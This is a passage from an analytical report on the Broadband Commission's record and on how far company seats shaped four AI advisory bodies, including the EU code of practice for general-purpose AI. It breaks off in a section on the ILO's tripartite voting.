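The ITU and UNESCO founded the Broadband Commission with Kagame and Slim in 2010, when many governments were including broadband in their recovery plans after the financial crisis. A co-founder and lead author of its first report recalls in Independent Australia that the ITU wanted to turn broadband from a technical subject into a central development goal. On its website, the Broadband Commission called itself a "UN advocacy engine".

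More than 170 people served on the Broadband Commission over the years, around 50 at a time. *The State of Broadband* (2025), the Broadband Commission's final report on its targets, lists the 47 members as of June 2025. The table sorts them the same way as the founding members of the Commission.

| Group | Broadband Commission seats, 2025 | Share | Share of the Commission, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
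| Companies and investment funds | 18 | 38% | 61% |
| Industry associations | 2 | 4% | 2% |
| National governments and regulators | 6 | 13% | 18% |
| UN and other international organisations | 15 | 32% | 14% |
| Universities | 2 | 4% | 0% |
| Non-profits | 4 | 9% | 5% |

Seventeen of the 18 company members came from the telecommunications industry. Nine represented network operators, four satellite companies and three equipment makers. The other was Slim, whose family controls the operator América Móvil. Bharti, MTN, Orange and ZTE had seats on both commissions, and MTN's Ralph Mupita has served on both.

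Companies held a smaller share of the seats on the Broadband Commission than they do on the AI for Good Global Commission, and its members included some of the kinds of people critics say the newer body lacks. Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University and Mercedes Aráoz of the Universidad del Pacífico held academic seats. Baroness Beeban Kidron represented the 5Rights Foundation, a children's rights group that later signed the open letter about the AI commission. The ITU therefore had recent experience of seating academics and a rights group alongside chief executives.

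The Broadband Commission also lists "funding commissioners" for 2021 to 2023, members whose contributions supported the secretariat, the working groups and advocacy. It does not list the amounts. Of the 18 entries over those three years, 15 are telecoms, satellite or equipment companies, the mobile operators' association GSMA, or Slim. The telecoms regulator of the United Arab Emirates appears twice and Microsoft once.

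Members did much of their work in 36 working groups on subjects such as school data and small firms' internet access. The main product was a yearly *State of Broadband* report. Its 15 editions contain more than 70 recommendations, according to the Broadband Commission.

### Two rounds of targets

The Broadband Commission set itself numerical targets with deadlines, which the AI for Good Global Commission has not done so far. In 2011 it adopted targets for 2015. Every country was to have a broadband plan or include broadband in its rules on universal access, and 40% of households in developing countries were to have internet access. ICT Pulse (2015) also lists goals of having 60% of people online worldwide, 50% in developing countries and 15% in the least developed countries, the UN's category for the poorest and most vulnerable economies.

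By mid-2015, 148 countries had a national broadband plan and 42 had none. About 43.4% of the world's people were online, and 35.3% in developing countries, Total Telecom (2015) reported. The Broadband Commission acknowledged that it had missed its targets and thought the world was unlikely to reach them before 2020. That forecast was about right for the main target, 60% of people online, which the world reached in 2020.

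In 2018 it issued seven targets for 2025. The table combines the results in its final report with later figures from the ITU.

| Target for 2025 | Latest result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Every country has a funded broadband plan, or includes broadband in its definition of universal access | 167 countries had a plan or similar document in 2024, down from 170 in 2022 | Missed |
| Basic broadband costs less than 2% of monthly income per person in developing countries | Mobile: met as a world average and in every region except Africa. Fixed: met only in Europe | Partly met |
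| Share of people online: 75% worldwide, 65% in low- and middle-income countries, 35% in the least developed | 74%, about 69% and 34% in 2025 | Two parts narrowly missed, one apparently met |
| 60% of young people and adults have basic digital skills | Between 22 and 39 countries supply data, depending on the skill | Unknown |
| 40% of the world's people use digital financial services | 64% of people aged 15 and over made or received a digital payment in 2021 | Met worldwide, but not in many poorer countries |
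| Halve the share of small businesses without a connection, sector by sector | Little data outside rich countries | Unknown |
| Women and men benefit equally across the other targets | 77% of men and 71% of women were online in 2025 | Missed |

The 69% is calculated from ITU figures for 2025, because the final report's figure for low- and middle-income countries, 54% in 2024, is inconsistent with its figures of 68% for the world and 93% for rich countries. The 54% may describe lower-middle-income countries alone. The ITU counted 2.2 billion people offline in 2025, 96% of them in low- and middle-income countries. The other 4%, or 88 million people, were the 6% of people in rich countries who were offline, so rich countries had almost 1.5 billion people. That leaves about 6.7 billion people in the rest of the world, of whom 2.1 billion were offline and 69% were online.

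Internet use also fell short of the worldwide and least-developed-country targets by less than the ITU has revised its estimates. The ITU first put the world's share online in 2024 at 68% and later raised it to 71%. The gender target is a clearer failure, because women's internet use in the least developed countries fell from 74% of men's in 2019 to 70% in 2024.

Two of the seven targets put little pressure on anyone because nobody could measure them. Outsiders could check the results of the other five. A trade publication could report a failure in 2015 because the Broadband Commission had defined success.

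### Two verdicts

At the launch of the AI for Good Global Commission, Kagame said that the Broadband Commission had delivered "in the sense that every continent witnessed more connectivity", including Africa, according to allAfrica. Benioff hoped the new commission would have a similar impact.

Munga, the Carnegie fellow who sees an opening for Africa in the AI for Good Commission, is less impressed by the Broadband Commission, on which it is modeled. She counts more than seventy recommendations in fifteen reports, and several ambitious targets that were missed. She writes that the target to "get everyone online" remains unmet, most of all in Africa, where 36% of people use the internet. She concludes that advocacy "does not always translate into target attainment".

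Both have their facts right. Kagame compares the world with how it was in 2010, and Munga compares it with what the Broadband Commission set out to achieve. Finding out whether the commission changed anything would require comparing the world with how it would have looked without the commission, which is much harder.

### Would people have come online anyway?

In 2010, 28.5% of the world's people used the internet. In 2025, 74% did, according to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025). But the share had been rising for years before the Broadband Commission existed. The first four rows below use data from the United Nations' *Internet usage* (2023), and the last uses ITU's *Statistics*.

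| Period | Share of people online | Gain in percentage points | Average gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2005 | 5.3% to 15.6% | 10.3 | 2.1 |
| 2005 to 2010 | 15.6% to 28.5% | 12.9 | 2.6 |
| 2010 to 2015 | 28.5% to 40.0% | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 2015 to 2020 | 40.0% to 59.6% | 19.6 | 3.9 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 60% to 74% | 14 | 2.8 |

During the Broadband Commission's first five years, growth was slightly slower than in the five years before. It sped up after 2015 and then slowed again.

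If the share had kept rising at its earlier rate of 2.6 points a year after 2010, it would have reached about 67% in 2025. The actual figure was seven points higher, a difference of more than half a billion people. A supporter could credit the commission with that difference, but growth might not have stayed at the earlier rate without it. New technologies often spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of those left are poor, old or hard to reach. If internet use followed that pattern, it would have grown faster in the middle period with or without a commission.

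Relative to the starting level, however, growth was faster in the five years before the Broadband Commission began than in any period since. The share online rose by 83% between 2005 and 2010, then by 40%, 49% and 23% in the next three periods.

The figures for sub-Saharan Africa support Kagame's view better. The share of people online was 2% in 2005, 6% in 2010, 16% in 2015 and 31.5% in 2020, so the gain in percentage points grew with each period. But the share had already tripled between 2005 and 2010, from a very low base.

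Other causes contributed to the growth everywhere. Smartphones became cheaper, operators built faster mobile networks, and a price war began in India after the operator Jio entered the market in 2016. The pandemic then moved school and office work online. ISPreview, a British trade site, judged in 2015 that competition and demand had driven most of the progress, rather than UN pressure or money. This was an opinion, not based on a study, but the timing of the growth is at least consistent with it.

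Better evidence would come from comparing countries that changed a policy on the Broadband Commission's advice with similar countries that did not, to see where internet use rose faster. That comparison could still mislead, because governments that take such advice probably care more about broadband to begin with. Kagame and Munga offer no such comparison, and neither does the Broadband Commission's final report.

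### Effects that are easier to trace

The Broadband Commission's influence is more likely to show in national broadband plans, because governments write them and the Commission asked them to. The number of countries with a plan rose from 102 in 2010 to 148 in 2015, and the ITU credited the increase to the Commission's advocacy. Ministers and regulators sat on the Commission and could promote the idea in their own countries.

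The Broadband Commission deserves only some of the credit for the spread of national broadband plans. More than half of the world's countries had a plan before it could have persuaded anybody, and many of the plans still running in 2015 dated from around 2010, according to the Broadband Commission (2015). The financial crisis had given governments a separate reason to adopt them. A plan also does not guarantee a network. The target for 2025 called for *funded* plans, but the final count of 167 includes any strategic document that emphasises broadband. Some plans expired without a successor, partly because governments had moved on to wider digital strategies.

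Munga credits the Broadband Commission with having "seeded" Giga, a joint project of the ITU and UNICEF to connect schools to the internet. The ITU calls the commission "instrumental in catalyzing" Giga, a declaration on children's safety online, and EQUALS, a partnership on the digital gender gap. In its closing message, the Broadband Commission named Giga and EQUALS among the initiatives that continue parts of its work.

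Somebody could check a claim like this with minutes or emails showing who proposed Giga, at which meeting, and who agreed to pay. The heads of the ITU and UNICEF both had seats on the Broadband Commission, so it may have brought them to the idea sooner, but two UN agencies can start a project without a commission. The number of schools Giga has connected is a separate matter, and much of the credit for that would go to the people who did the work.

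The price target had a smaller but visible effect because it gave officials a common measure, which a minister can use to show a parliament that local prices are too high. In 2024, 114 of 188 economies met the 2% threshold for mobile or fixed broadband, nine more than the year before, but the threshold did not necessarily cause any price to fall.

The Broadband Commission therefore probably helped put subjects on agendas and start some projects, but the evidence that it brought many people online is weak.

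### Did its advice favour its members?

The Broadband Commission's advice to build more networks suited both telecoms companies and people without a connection. Their interests could differ over who should pay, and on that question the commission's best-documented advice tended to favour the companies.

Many countries make operators pay into a universal service fund, which subsidises networks in places that are unprofitable to serve. They also pay for licences and spectrum, the radio frequencies that mobile networks use. Operators have long argued that large internet companies fill the networks with traffic without paying a fair share of the cost.

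A Broadband Commission working group took up the subject in *21st Century Financing Models for Bridging Broadband Connectivity Gaps* (2021). Bocar Ba, head of the telecoms operators' association SAMENA, co-chaired the group with an executive of the operator Zain. Ten of its 22 members came from operators, satellite companies and their associations. The others included a Rwandan minister, an official from Spain's economy ministry, Sachs and several heads of international organisations. No member represented Google, Facebook or Netflix. A consultant did the interviews and the writing, and SAMENA and Zain compiled the report.

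The group made four main recommendations:

- Widen the circle of those who pay for connectivity to include digital companies and others who benefit from it.
- Reserve part of what the telecoms and technology sector already pays to governments for spending on connectivity.
- Reform universal service funds, which often spend their money badly or not at all.
- Create an international fund for broadband.

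The report calls higher contributions from operators unsustainable and aims to reduce their compulsory payments over time. It urges governments to avoid special taxes on the sector's equipment, devices and services, and it lists the cost of spectrum among the obstacles to building networks. As an example of returning money to the sector, it describes a US spectrum auction from which satellite operators were due up to 9.7 billion dollars for vacating frequencies early. About half was for Intelsat, whose chief executive was a member of the working group. The US regulator had decided on the payments independently of the group, but a note about the connection would have helped readers.

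The Broadband Commission's position on this advice was confusing. The full report says it does not necessarily reflect the views of the commission's members, but also that the commission fully endorsed its strategic recommendations. The Broadband Commission's executive summary, which contains those recommendations, has its own disclaimer.

Members who liked the conclusions paid little attention to the disclaimers. Denis O'Brien, the chairman of the Caribbean operator Digicel and a member of the working group, called the document "the Commission's report". O'Brien (2022), in *Advancing universal connectivity through global thought leadership*, used it to argue that governments should oblige big technology companies to negotiate payments with network operators. He wrote that six companies accounted for over half of all internet traffic. His article appeared in that year's *State of Broadband*,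 so an operator's argument reached governments through a publication of two UN agencies. Later, the Broadband Commission's *Spotlight on Commissioner Bocar BA* listed the financing work among the body's "impactful initiatives".

The proposal has serious opponents. When the European Commission consulted on a similar idea, ITIF, a Washington think tank, argued in *Feedback to the European Commission on the Future of the Electronic Communications* (2023) that content providers already invest heavily in networks and that compulsory fees would be unfair. A working group that included Netflix or Google would have had to answer this argument, or at least record the disagreement.

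*By Invitation Only*, an earlier critique in an academic journal, objected that the Broadband Commission's first report considered only private companies as providers. It mentioned alternatives such as state-funded networks, cooperatives and community ownership, and argued for treating broadband as a public utility. The critique addresses the first report's recommendations, not later results, and it applies less well to the 2021 report, which covers community networks and public-private partnerships.

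None of this meets Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because the members' interests may have coincided with the public's. Operators build most of the networks, and a tax on phones falls hardest on poor customers. The Alliance for Affordable Internet, which campaigns for lower prices, also recommends cutting taxes on cheap handsets.

The working group chose to concentrate on money for infrastructure, which was its members' business, although by its own account far more people were offline within reach of a network than beyond it. In 2022, about 38% of the world's people had mobile broadband coverage but did not use it, and 5% had no coverage, according to industry estimates in the final report on the targets. The cost of phones and a lack of skills held back many of those who had coverage, and the working group did propose help with both.

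It is as hard to establish whether the advice influenced any government as it is to measure the Broadband Commission's effect on internet use. Four large European operators, including Orange, were making the same demand directly. Supporters who credit the Commission with new internet users lack evidence that it brought them online, and critics who blame it for the idea's progress would need the same kind of evidence.

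### What carries over to AI

The Commission's work on AI Access most closely resembles the Broadband Commission's task. Its telecoms and cloud members gain customers as access spreads and need little persuading, so the Commission may well help to start projects like Giga. As with the Broadband Commission, it will be hard to tell how much of any progress is due to its work. If twice as many Africans use AI in 2030, that alone will not show that the commissioners contributed, because people are taking up AI without their help.

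AI Trust is less like broadband. A new mast costs an operator money but brings in customers, whereas an independent safety test that delays a release by three months may only cost a developer money. The Broadband Commission rarely had to consider advising its members to sell less or later. Some limits could still suit companies on the AI for Good Commission. Pfizer and Adecco have reason to want reliable systems from their suppliers, and a developer might accept strict tests if its rivals had to pass them too.

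Progress on trust is also harder to measure than growth in internet use. If a survey found that more people trust AI, the cause could be better systems or better advertising. The Broadband Commission had a mild version of this problem with digital skills, and after seven years it could not tell whether it had met its target.

The Commission has a wider range of businesses than its predecessor. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the six companies that O'Brien accused of not paying for networks, now sit on it with the operators Bharti, MTN, Orange and Vodafone. The operators could not easily get the Commission to endorse charging the technology companies for networks, because those companies would be there to object. Some commissioners would also object to a proposal to make AI developers liable for harm, but no commissioner from a consumer group or a trade union would be there to argue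 for it.

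## Do company seats change what an advisory body says?

Four recent advisory bodies on AI are a better test of company influence than the Broadband Commission, because companies and their critics wanted different wording in the bodies' advice. Companies probably got passages softened or cut in two of the four, both in the EU. But other causes could explain part of each change, and some passages became stricter while companies lobbied against them.

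An ideal test would have an early text, a final text, proof that companies asked for the changes between them, and no other likely reason for those changes. Each case below is graded good, fair or poor by how close it comes to that ideal, and none is graded good. The grades don't measure how companies behaved.

| Body | Authors or members | From companies | Others | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
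| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2018 to 2020 | 52 | 23 (44%) | 19 from academia, 10 from civil society | Write non-binding guidelines and recommendations |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, 2023 to 2024 | 39 | 5 (13%) | Officials, academics, civil society | Recommend |
| US AI Safety and Security Board, 2024 to 2025 | 22 | 13 (59%) | 3 public officials, 6 from civil society, universities and think tanks | Advise a government department |
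| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025 | 13 | 0 | Independent experts | Write a voluntary code for complying with a law |

Companies held almost the same share of seats on the US board as on the AI for Good Global Commission, where they hold 61%. The EU code had no company authors, so it is a useful case for seeing what companies can achieve through access to the people writing a text.

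### The EU expert group and its red lines

The European Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI and then recommend policy. The counts in the table come from slides that Metzinger (2019), a philosopher in the group, prepared for a meeting at the European Parliament. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta included lobbying associations and counted 26 industry representatives, half the group.

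Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the job of defining "red lines", or things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they drew up a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger said that many industry members then pushed to delete the term "red lines". Neither that term nor "non-negotiable" appears in the guidelines the group published in April 2019.

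Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, gave a similar account. She said industry members played down AI's risks, especially Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of Digitaleurope, a lobbying association whose members include Google, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Pachl, Bonefeld-Dahl made sure "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Two members with different jobs agree about who wanted the change, but both had argued against it and lost.

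Other facts fit less well with a story of companies against everyone else. Bergmann worked for a company and helped to write the red lines. The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that become too intelligent to control, to little more than a footnote, under pressure from two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave if the concerns stayed in. Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics, but neither he nor Dignum held a company seat. Haggstrom, a mathematician who had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use, shared his disappointment with the result in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019).

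How the group made decisions may have mattered more than who was on it. Metzinger's slides show that it aimed for consensus at its meetings in early 2019. This meant that two professors could remove a section by threatening to walk out, and a few determined company members could remove two words. If the AI for Good Global Commission also works by consensus, cutting the companies' 27 seats to ten would still leave them able to block a sentence.

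In his slides, Metzinger called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" but also much better than anything China or the United States had. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he described them as a compromise he was not proud of, but the best in the world on the subject. The guidelines still discussed weapons, scoring, identification and hidden AI, but as "critical concerns" instead of limits.

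In June 2019, two months after the guidelines came out, the same 52 experts published policy recommendations that called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had shared responsibility for drafting the proposals on regulation. Company members either had no veto over firm prohibitions or did not use it against this one.

The EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024, went further on some of the subjects.

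| What Metzinger and Bergmann wanted to rule out | What the AI Act does |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, whether a public body or a company does it |
| Automatic identification by facial recognition | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people |
| AI systems that hide what they are | Does not ban them, but requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious |
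| Autonomous weapons | Does not cover them, because military uses fall outside the Act |

The law included prohibitions even though "red lines" had been deleted from the guidelines, but companies could still have gained time. Metzinger defines "ethics-washing" in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation, and Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and the bans took effect in February 2025, but nobody can say whether they would have come sooner if the guidelines had contained red lines.

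The European Commission also had its own preferences. Metzinger and another ethicist from the group later complained that the Commission had not listened to its experts when writing its 2020 policy paper on AI, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*.

This case gets a fair grade. It has named witnesses and a known change of wording, but the witnesses were all on one side and the group's own later work suggests the opposite.

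### The UN advisory body

The UN Secretary-General set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023. Its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika of Google, who is now a commissioner. The other members included one employee each from OpenAI, Microsoft, Sony and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. All of them served in a personal capacity.

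The interim report of December 2023 listed seven functions that international governance of AI should perform, starting with regular scientific assessment and ending with holding people to agreed norms. It did not propose particular institutions. For the last function, the members would not rule out binding rules with enforcement.

The final report of September 2024 made seven concrete proposals:

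- an international scientific panel
- a policy dialogue twice a year
- an exchange on technical standards
- a network to help countries build their capacity
- a global fund
- a framework for data
- a small AI office in the UN secretariat

The members also discussed an international agency that could monitor and enforce rules. They left it for later, in case the risks became more acute.

A critic could see Google's influence in that decision, because an enforcement agency would constrain Google. But governments probably had at least as much reason to avoid one, since few want foreign inspectors examining their AI programmes. The members may also have dropped the idea because they expected states to reject it. The two reports do not record who argued for what.

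States adopted the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, three days after the final report came out. Both were already in the compact's first draft, from April 2024, so diplomats did not get them from the final report, though the interim report may have influenced them. States made the Global Dialogue yearly instead of twice-yearly. On the fund, they asked only for options for voluntary financing, and the fund was still a proposal in 2026.

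The fund is the proposal that would most clearly benefit a company like Google, because poorer countries would spend some of the money on computing power. Developing countries also wanted the fund, so its inclusion in the report is not evidence of corporate capture. States did not pay for it, which suggests that a company co-chair could do little to get a proposal adopted.

The reports are poor evidence that company seats change what an advisory body says. Companies had few seats, governments' wishes explain the main differences between the reports as well as companies' wishes do, and no member has publicly described company pressure the way Metzinger did.

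### The US board of chief executives

In April 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security launched an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members. President Biden had required it in an executive order, according to Biometric Update's *DHS forms new board to advise on AI deployments in critical infrastructure*. The board's task was to advise on the safe use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as transport, according to the launch release in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024).

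All 13 company members of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board were chief executives. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Ed Bastian of Delta Air Lines and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has now served on two such bodies. The mayor of Seattle and Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also had seats. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board* reported that members planned to meet quarterly, while the commission meets once a year.

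The board and the department published one framework, in November 2024. Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) summarises it as a division of roles among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. Its voluntary measures for developers included testing their models for dangerous capabilities and supporting independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure.

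The framework fell between self-regulation and public oversight because it included independent assessment but no authority to enforce it. The department had no general power to regulate developers, so any framework it published was likely to be voluntary. The lack of enforcement is therefore little evidence of company influence.

The board ended in January 2025, when the Trump administration revoked Biden's order and dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees. Having thirteen chief executives on the board did not prevent this. The AI for Good Global Commission does not depend on one national government in this way, because a UN agency set it up.

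This case also gets a poor grade because there is nothing to compare. The board did not publish an earlier draft, and executives and civil rights leaders both helped produce the text.

### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act sets general duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks that come with those models' capabilities. The code of practice details how to comply. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the Act but can show that it complies in another way, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains.

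Thirteen experts wrote the code as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. The EU's AI Office chose them partly for their independence, including a lack of financial interests, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text on 10 July 2025. Outsiders can therefore trace a passage from one version to the next, which they cannot do for the US board.

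#### Access to the authors

Almost 1,400 participants joined the first round of drafting, according to *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025). Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the process using interviews with insiders and leaked lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* names Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic among the 15 American companies that made up nearly half of the invitation list.

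Other participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for their favourites. In the meetings they could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft, when the organisers told them only minor changes were still possible, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19.

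The European Commission rejected the criticism. According to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, a spokesman said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the third draft, which lists "provider workshops" as part of the process. A better defence is that the AI Act gives model providers the leading role in such a code and other groups a supporting one, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the organisers to include civil society at all.

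The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. One, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award. Another, Intellera, belongs to Accenture, which sells AI services and now has a commissioner. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the campaigners took their objection to the European Ombudsman. Insiders told them that the consultants prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. That could have affected which comments the experts noticed, but the campaigners did not identify any passage that the consultants changed.

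#### The case of discrimination

The best evidence of company influence concerns discrimination. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*. The second draft divided risks into those that companies had to assess and "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft then used identical wording in papers for EU member states to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional group. The experts moved it there in the third draft.

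*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a European Policy Centre briefing (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025), places the demotion of discrimination one draft earlier. That is probably a mistake, because it would mean the two companies were asking for a change that had already been made.

The text changed in the way the companies requested, but the experts had another possible reason for changing it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a simple system for sorting job applications can discriminate. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs mentioned "challenging legal constraints" and asked for the duties to apply only to risks specific to the most capable models. They may have moved discrimination because they read the law that way, regardless of what Google and Microsoft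 wanted.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called that reading too narrow, noting that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of such risks. The legal explanation is therefore reasonable but not compelling, and lobbying may have made the experts more willing to accept it.

Torchio and Goodgeri welcomed the final code for no longer ranking systemic risks, but part of the ranking remains. An appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Non-discrimination, privacy and the environment appear in a longer list of examples that companies draw on when they look for further risks.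 This gives non-discrimination a firmer place than "potential consideration" did, but a weaker one than it had in the first draft.

#### What happened after the third draft

Many of the changes between the second and third drafts of the EU AI Code of Practice favoured companies. For example, the experts replaced a duty to check outside datasets for copyright problems with "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about them. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that leading American firms had exclusive access to the latest version by late June 2025. Paul Nemitz had just retired from the European Commission. If companies controlled the process, the final text should have moved further in their favour.

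The actual changes went in both directions. Most of the comparison below comes from *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields.

| Subject | Third draft | Final code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data from pirate websites | "Reasonable efforts" to avoid it | A firm commitment not to, for sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent infringers | Stricter |
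| Output that infringes copyright | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | A commitment to technical safeguards | Stricter |
| Records of serious incidents | Keep for three years | Keep for five years | Stricter |
| Protecting models from theft | Meet at least a named security standard | Set and justify one's own security goal | Looser |
| Publishing summaries of safety reports | Expected for every model | Not required for models as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed | Looser |

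The copyright changes are the strongest evidence against capture. A participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies' resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" their resistance on copyright. Yet the experts strengthened the copyright chapter during the months when companies reportedly had the best access. Torchio and Goodgeri still consider it too weak, because its main limits apply only to data companies collect by crawling the web, not to data they get in other ways, such as from their own users. Companies may have accepted firm promises in exchange for keeping them narrow.

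Companies must still let external evaluators test a new model that poses systemic risks, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe. Torchio and Goodgeri regret that the experts removed protection for whistleblowers, though signatories still promise not to retaliate against staff and to provide internal channels for reporting problems. The chairs themselves wanted more protection and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel.

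#### Pressure from outside the drafting

Companies were not alone in wanting a weaker code. The US vice president, JD Vance, attacked EU regulation of AI in Paris in February 2025, a month before the third draft. The US mission to the EU sent its letter against the code in April, too late to affect that draft but in time for the final one. Marcelin and Apraxine also describe a shift within the EU from regulating AI to becoming competitive in it, and chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause. Crediting Google with a softer sentence would require showing that these other pressures would not have produced it.

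Only companies could sign the code, which gave them a power the other participants lacked. Meta announced in February that it would not sign, five months before the final text came out. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some EU officials had come to measure the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let companies bargain by threatening not to. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without them. The AI for Good Global Commission could face the same problem. If it wants Nvidia and Amazon to sign a call to action, each can ask for changes first and use the threat of not signing to get them, whether or not it has a seat.

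The threat had limits, as 24 providers had signed by March 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Meta was still refusing. Most companies complained and then complied, probably because the law would bind them anyway. No such law backs the Commission's calls to action, so a company that refused to sign one would have a stronger bargaining position in Geneva than it had in Brussels.

Disputes over the text continue. A member of the European Parliament complained that the code seems, in some circumstances, to exempt companies from keeping the energy-use information the Act requires. The European Commission had replied that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. The European Ombudswoman announced an inquiry in *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* and asked for a first meeting by 20 March 2026.

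The code is fair evidence, the best of the four. It shows that companies asked for particular changes and got some of them, but the law and the politics of 2025 also favored those changes. It also shows that companies can still have access to the authors when they aren't allowed to be authors themselves.

### A keynote at the AI for Good summit

The AI researcher Abeba Birhane has complained about how the ITU handled her keynote at the AI for Good summit on 8 July 2025, exactly a year before the Commission first met. She had served on the UN's advisory body with Manyika, and later led the study that catalogued 27 mechanisms of corporate influence. In Birhane (2025), in *AI for Good [Appearance?]*, she writes that she sent the organisers her slides a week before the talk, and that two hours before it they told her to alter it substantially or change it to a fireside chat without slides.

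She and the organisers went through the slides one by one. She removed mentions of Gaza, Palestine and Israel, changed "genocide" to "war crimes", and took out a slide about Meta's alleged use of pirated data. She refused to remove a slide that read "No AI for War Crimes" and showed the logos of Microsoft, Amazon, Google Cloud, Palantir and Cisco. She told Goudarzi (2025), in *AI for good, with caveats*, that the organisers suggested adding hundreds of other logos so that the slide would not single out those five companies. They then told her to withdraw but relented about ten minutes later, and she gave the talk with the slide included. Digital Watch's *AI for social good* (2025) summarises her talk as arguing that current AI systems perpetuate harm instead of doing social good.

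The ITU replied that speakers at the summit were free to give their own views on technology's place in society. Coda Story, a news site that published a shorter version of Birhane's essay, noted that the agency did not deny demanding the cuts. Birhane has put her original and altered slides online, so anyone can check what changed, but only she has described the conversation in detail.

The organisers may have had reasons unrelated to companies. Most of the words they objected to concerned the war in Gaza, and a UN agency has to deal with governments on every side of it. That does not explain their objection to the slide about Meta, which had nothing to do with the war. They may have worried about a lawsuit, since the slide accused a company of breaking the law, or about offending a company that sends speakers to the summit. By Birhane's count, only eight of the 82 speakers on the main stage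 came from academia or civil society.

No evidence has emerged that Meta or any other company asked for the changes, so the incident is a poor test of company pressure. It is better evidence that ITU staff were willing to protect companies from criticism without being asked, at a summit where those companies had no formal say. The ITU now provides the Commission's secretariat.

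## Can membership and conflict-of-interest rules limit company influence?

ITU staff, not members of any commission, wanted Birhane's slides changed, so fewer company seats would not have helped her. Rules that limit company influence therefore have to cover a body's officials and funders as well as its members. International organisations have tried giving industry a fixed share of the votes, excluding it, making interests public, and vetting companies before working with them.

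### Fixed shares of the vote

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency with 187 member states, has given employers votes since 1919. Under its constitution, each state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to a yearly conference. Each delegate votes individually, so a worker delegate can vote against their own government.

Governments nominate all four delegates, but must choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative employers' organisations and unions. The conference can reject a delegate whom a government chose improperly. If a government sends an employer but no worker, the employer may speak but not vote. The Governing Body, which runs the ILO between conferences, has the same ratio, with 28 government members, 14 employers and 14 workers. The employer and worker delegates elect their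 own members to it.

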